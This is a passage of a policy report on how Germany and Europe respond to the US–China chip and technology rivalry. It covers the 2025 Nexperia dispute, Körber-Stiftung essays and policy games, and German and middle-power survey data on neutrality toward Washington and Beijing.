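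The restraint ended with Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by a listed firm, including Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block the company's management decisions, citing the risk that Europe would lose Nexperia's technology and production. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries warned that they would run out of parts. China began to allow exemptions in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order.

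Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips, many of them from silicon wafers that it processes in Hamburg and sends to China for packaging. A survey that covered only advanced chips from Taiwan, or only where companies make their wafers, would have missed this dependency. The foundation's advice to look for pressure points was sound, but governments need to apply it to every stage of production and include American rules among the pressure points.

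Chip companies know these details better than most officials. The 2021 game brought together experts, politicians and officials, but the foundation's description of the players does not mention business. In April 2025, the EUISS invited thirteen specialists in export controls, compliance and related subjects from ten leading European chip companies and research organisations. Institut Montaigne's *Semiconductors: European views on four 2029 tech transfer regime scenarios* draws on their views to help the European Commission and EU governments design rules for transferring technology. The companies can tell officials how a rule would affect their supply chains, but they are not neutral judges of which sales are dangerous because they want to keep selling.

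Europe has acted on parts of the agenda. Sabine Weyand, then the European Commission's director-general for trade, wrote in the same Körber-Stiftung volume as Shigenoi that the EU had tightened its export controls, created an instrument against economic blackmail and was examining whether European investment abroad could leak sensitive technology. More recently, the Commission allowed Germany to subsidise four semiconductor plants, according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Halbleiter* (2026). New plants would help in a dispute like Nexperia's only if Europe could also package the chips. No public evidence connects any of these measures to the Policy Game.

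Experts do not think the preparations are complete, either. In 2026 SWP published a chapter on how Berlin and Brussels should prepare in case Washington used Europe's dependence on American technology against it. That April, Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* urged governments to learn from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and step up their planning for Taiwan. Chatham House, the foundation's partner in the game, was still making a version of the first recommendation five years later.

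### Essays and interviews on the technology rivalry

Technology was barely a topic when The Berlin Pulse first appeared. Its 2017 interview with Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, reprinted in The Diplomat as *Yan Xuetong on How Germany and China Should Rethink the Global Order* (2017), does not mention chips, export controls or AI. Yan named trade and the environment as the obvious fields for cooperation and proposed that Germany and China also develop new international norms. He saw no common interest that could support an alliance between China and European states.

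Three years later, the Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse 2020/21* (2020) published an American and a Chinese specialist's answers to the question of whether the dispute over 5G equipment would force Germany to take sides. Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thought the time for choosing had already passed. She argued that Europeans would side with the country that favoured an open internet, and could not side with one that held a million people in camps because of their ethnicity and religion. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, advised Europeans to listen to both powers and then decide for themselves, and described Europe as "a side for others to choose from".

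Schake expected shared values to settle technology questions, while Yao expected Europeans to judge each question by their interests. Yao's advice appeals to a trading country like Germany. It also suits Beijing, because a Europe that decides case by case is less likely to join American restrictions. Washington's 2022 controls fit neither expectation well. European companies objected to them despite the shared values, and Washington applied them to European technology without waiting for Europe to choose.

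Peter Altmaier and Pauline Neville-Jones disagreed about decoupling in the same edition. Altmaier, then Germany's economics minister, warned that a rapid loosening of US–China economic ties would harm both countries, because competition in shared markets produces innovation and growth. Neville-Jones, a former British security adviser, wrote that decoupling had already begun, and blamed Chinese conduct such as the theft of industrial secrets. She wanted Europeans to seek a joint strategy with Washington, and suggested that Germany and Britain could also agree on security standards for export controls, Chinese investment and research cooperation. Her proposal comes closer than anything in the 2021 recommendations to the common position SWP later called for.

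By 2023 the German parliamentarian Norbert Röttgen, who had attended Liu Jianchao's breakfast that October, was calling for a "technological alliance" with the United States. He believed leadership in technology would decide the rivalry between democracies and autocracies. He argued that Germany and Europe had world-class scientists but were often worse than the Americans at turning research into products.

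Gao Qiqi, a political scientist at the East China University of Political Science and Law, gave almost the opposite advice in an interview for the same edition. He said that Europe and China both believed in state oversight of AI, whereas risk-taking entrepreneurs drove its development in the United States. Germany and China could therefore begin by cooperating on AI ethics and governance, he said.

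The interviewer pressed Gao on research with military uses and on the EU's plan to ban some uses of facial recognition. Gao replied that cooperation needed mutual trust and that every country had its own logic, which didn't really answer either concern. Two governments that both want to supervise AI may want to prevent quite different things. Gao also said that China was behind the United States in AI, but the interviewer did not ask whether the American chip controls, by then a year old, had contributed.

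The foundation's own reports became more cautious. In 2021 the organisers of the Taiwan game listed "expanding economic ties" among Europe's main strategic interests there, and noted that Europeans were still keen to engage with Beijing. The foundation's line on China changed after the 2024 game, in which German, French, Polish and British teams faced a Russian victory in Ukraine. *From Bad to Worse*, the report on that game, said European states should "prepare their economies for further decoupling" to cushion the long-term effects. This advice to prepare for a split, rather than cause one, is a single sentence in a recommendation mostly about Africa and other parts of the Global South, and it names no industry or technology.

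No title in the contents list of the Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse 2025/2026* (2025) is about chips, export controls or AI. The edition came out in November 2025, when carmakers were still worried about Nexperia's chips. However, the editors had conducted at least one of its interviews before the Nexperia dispute began.

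## How do Germans and experts in other middle powers see the US–China rivalry?

In the latest Berlin Pulse survey, published in November 2026, 83 per cent of Germans wanted their country to remain neutral between the United States and China, according to the Körber-Stiftung's *How Germany and other middle powers see a changing world*. Only 21 per cent rated relations with the United States as good. But far more Germans name the United States than China as their most important partner, and in 2025 most called China a major threat to the German economy.

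### The 2026 survey

The polling institute forsa surveyed about 1,500 eligible voters in September, according to DW's *Weapons, war and wavering trust* (2026). The Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel published a fuller account, which the Russian state-owned site ИноСМИ translated as *В ФРГ возросло число противников помощи Украине* (2026). That account reports 1,501 telephone interviews, and its figures match those of DW and the foundation where they overlap.

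With a random sample of that size, the margin of error for a share of 83 per cent is about two points, so chance cannot explain the majority. The question's wording may have enlarged it, but the foundation's summary doesn't quote the question or list the possible answers. If respondents could choose only between neutrality and siding with one of the powers, many who would rather decide case by case probably chose neutrality.

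We also can't tell whether the 83 per cent is a rise since 2025, because the illustrated results for that year include no question on neutrality. But opinion of the United States has clearly worsened. The share of Germans who rated relations as good fell from 74 per cent in 2024, under President Biden, to 27 per cent in 2025 and 21 per cent in 2026. That year 77 per cent called relations bad, as Lippert (2026) reported in *Americans Increasingly See Strains in U.S.-Germany Ties as Germans Remain Pessimistic*. More than three quarters of every party's supporters agreed, including those of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD).

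Germans have not found another partner to replace the United States. They still name France most often as their country's most important partner, but the share who do so fell from 46 to 40 per cent in a year. The share naming the United States slipped from 26 to 24 per cent, which may be chance, and 4 per cent named China. Support for a more active German role in international crises also fell, from 48 to 40 per cent. Some of the support for neutrality may therefore come from people who want Germany to keep out of foreign disputes in general.

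### China and the United States as threats

The 2025 results contain more detail on China. According to the Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse Survey 2025 / 2026* (2025), forsa interviewed 1,503 people by telephone between 15 and 26 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. Forsa's *Meinungen zur Außenpolitik 2025* (2025) specifies that they were all eligible voters, so the results exclude foreign citizens living in Germany.

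| View among German respondents | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China's rising influence is negative | 61% | 50% |
| China is a major threat to Germany's economy | 56% | 59% |
| The United States is a major threat to Germany's economy | 17% | 38% |
| The United States is a partner in dealing with China | 49% | 31% |
| Germany should give Taiwan military assistance | 31% | 24% |

Germans had become less critical of China's influence, but few welcomed it. In 2025, 7 per cent called it positive and 42 per cent neutral, according to the Körber-Stiftung's *Transatlantische Beziehungen* (2025). The foundation changed pollsters after the 2024 survey, which Verian carried out (Körber-Stiftung 2024), and different institutes can get slightly different answers to the same question. However, the Pew Research Center, the foundation's American partner, found a similar softening in the United States, where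 the share calling China's influence bad had fallen by 10 points since 2023. The change in Germany is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

The share of Germans who saw China as a major economic threat barely changed, while the share who said the same of the United States more than doubled. The gap between the two shares shrank from 39 percentage points to 21. By then most German exports to the United States faced a 15 per cent tariff, and 73 per cent of Germans thought Europe was too cautious in defending its economic interests against the Americans.

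The 2025 interviews ended three days before Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies such as Nexperia, so the answers don't reflect the chip shortage that followed. The interviews came after China's restrictions on rare earths that April.

Younger Germans are more likely than older ones to see China as a major economic threat. According to Pew Research Center's *German Views of the U.S.-Germany Relationship Turn Sharply Negative* (2025), 64 per cent of Germans aged 18 to 29 held this view, against 53 per cent of those aged 60 and over. The pattern is reversed in the United States, where 53 per cent of younger people and 73 per cent of older people held it.

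Germans and Americans differ most on whether China is a military danger. Among Americans, 61 per cent saw China as a major military threat, compared with 9 per cent of Germans. Germans were also less worried about Chinese attempts to influence public opinion (34 per cent) than about Russian ones (54 per cent). Washington has justified its export controls on chips largely by China's military use of the technology. Few German voters see that danger, so a German government would probably find more support for similar controls if it spoke about dependence and industrial competition.

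In 2025, 52 per cent of Americans called Germany a partner in dealing with China, compared with 31 per cent of Germans who said the same about the United States.

Small differences between the German and American results call for some caution because, although Pew and the foundation write the questions together, Pew surveyed 1,015 Americans online while forsa telephoned Germans. When asked to name their country's most important partner, 36 per cent of Americans gave no answer, against about 16 per cent of Germans. Pew Research Center (2025) also advises care in comparing online and telephone results. The gap on China's military threat is far too large for the difference in method to explain.

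### What "neutral" can mean

A respondent who wants Germany to be neutral might mean that it should stay out of a war over Taiwan, refuse to join American trade restrictions, or keep an equal distance from both powers. The other answers make some of these readings more likely than others.

Few Germans seem to want equal distance from the United States and China. When asked in 2026 for their country's most important partner, they were six times as likely to name the United States as China. In the same survey, 64 per cent considered the American military bases in Germany important for national security. Even among AfD supporters, 57 per cent agreed. People who want to keep some 35,000 American troops in the country probably do not want Swiss-style neutrality.

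The evidence that Germans want to stay out of a war over Taiwan is stronger. Only about a quarter supported military aid for Taiwan in 2025, even though they were not asked about sending troops. This fits what the German team in the foundation's 2021 Taiwan simulation expected, that the public would be unwilling to get involved so far away. In the United States, too, only 32 per cent favoured such aid, and many were unsure.

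The survey answers are hardest to interpret on technology. Suppose the US government asked Germany to stop its companies from servicing chipmaking machines in China. One supporter of neutrality might object because Germany would be taking America's side. Another might agree if the German government had assessed the machines itself and found them dangerous. Both could have given the same answer to the survey, and the illustrated results for 2025 include no question on chips, AI or export controls that would distinguish their views.

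Most respondents saw China as an economic threat in 2025, with 59 per cent considering it a major threat and 31 per cent a minor one. The Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse 2024/25* (2024) reports that, a year earlier, 60 per cent supported greater economic independence from China even if it cost Germany jobs and income. Respondents could worry about China and still think that Germany would be worse off as a junior partner in an American campaign against it.

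The 42 per cent who called China's influence "neutral" in 2025 were judging whether that influence is good or bad, so their answers don't show what they think Germany should do.

### Do other polls contradict the call for neutrality?

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, another large German foundation, surveyed people across the EU and found them sceptical of China and in favour of depending on it less, even at some economic cost (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2026). This is compatible with neutrality, because a country that needs Chinese materials less is harder for Beijing to pressure and so freer to stay out of a dispute.

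Europeans also want more distance from the United States. In March 2026, 73 per cent of EU citizens said the Union should go its own way after decades of close cooperation with Washington, up from 63 per cent in 2024. The share naming the United States as Europe's most valuable ally had fallen by 20 points, but China had not become more popular as an alternative, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung. The Körber surveys show a similar pattern, although an EU-wide average can hide large differences between countries.

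Bertelsmann found that 71 per cent of EU citizens wanted the Union to be more active in world affairs, whereas only 40 per cent of Körber's respondents wanted more German involvement in crises. These results need not conflict, since a German may well want the EU to do more and Germany to do less. Writing in IP Quarterly after the 2025 survey, the Berlin Pulse's programme manager was sceptical of hopes for a more active Europe. He noted that calls for "more Europe" tend to grow louder when things are going badly elsewhere, and that it was unclear how a divided Europe would avoid being squeezed between Russia, China and the United States.

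A German poll by the institute Civey in July 2026 had similar results. A clear majority wanted to expand economic ties with countries other than China and the United States, according to ntv's *Mehrheit der Deutschen will Wirtschaftsbeziehungen jenseits von China und den USA ausbauen* (2026). Respondents were more divided on accepting higher costs to make Europe more economically independent, with nearly half in favour and about a third sceptical, according to the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Mehrheit wünscht sich weniger Abhängigkeit von China und USA* (2026).

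That is lower than the 60 per cent who accepted losses in 2024, but it doesn't prove that Germans have become less willing to accept them. The foundation had asked about independence from China alone, while Civey asked about Europe's economic independence in general. Both questions were also hypothetical. People who accept job losses in a telephone interview may be thinking of someone else's job, and support could drop quickly once a particular factory was at risk.

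These polls suggest that de-risking has more support in Germany than siding with Washington does, and a government could pursue it without asking voters to give up neutrality. None of the polls found that most Germans wanted both neutrality and full participation in American export controls, which would be a contradiction. Neutrality would be harder to maintain if a measure served both to de-risk and to side with Washington, as a ban on selling chipmaking equipment might.

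### Experts in five countries

The Körber Emerging Middle Powers Initiative, the foundation's survey programme for experts, has produced three reports.

| Report | Countries | When the survey ran |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa | 16 October to 29 November 2023 |
| 2025 | Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa | Autumn 2024 |
| 2026 | The same four and Indonesia | Not stated in the foundation's overview |

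Kantar Public, now called Verian, ran the first survey. The foundation's current partners are the BRICS Policy Center in Brazil, Gateway House in India, the Foreign Policy Community of Indonesia and the South African Institute of International Affairs. The foundation's overview of the three reports highlights no result on the US–China rivalry or on technology. It highlights only one question from the 2026 report, which asked experts to name their country's top three foreign-policy priorities.

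The experts in the first two surveys answered before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Their opinions of Washington may have changed as sharply since then as those of the German public, so the "2025" report is a poor guide to opinion in that year. The 2026 report also added Indonesia, so its totals for all countries are not comparable with earlier ones, though each country's results can be compared with its own earlier results.

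An average across the five countries would mean little. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa all belong to BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia, whereas Germany is a NATO member. India also has a disputed border with China, which gives its experts a reason for concern that Brazilian experts don't have. To Germans, "neutrality" might mean keeping some distance from a military ally, while to Indians it might mean continuing a long tradition of avoiding alliances.

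The organisers choose whom to invite, so the results of these surveys cannot represent public opinion. Forsa can calculate a margin of error because it draws a random sample of German voters, but there is no comparable register of foreign-policy experts. The 2026 report drew on an average of roughly 200 experts per country. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and nobody can calculate one for a hand-picked group.

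The experts' jobs also set them apart from their fellow citizens and affect their answers. They follow foreign policy for a living, and some advise governments or hold office. An Indian specialist may have a firm opinion on chip controls, an issue most Indian voters have never considered. The experts' answers help show which arguments circulate among people close to decisions, but they could be a very poor guide to public opinion in India or Brazil.
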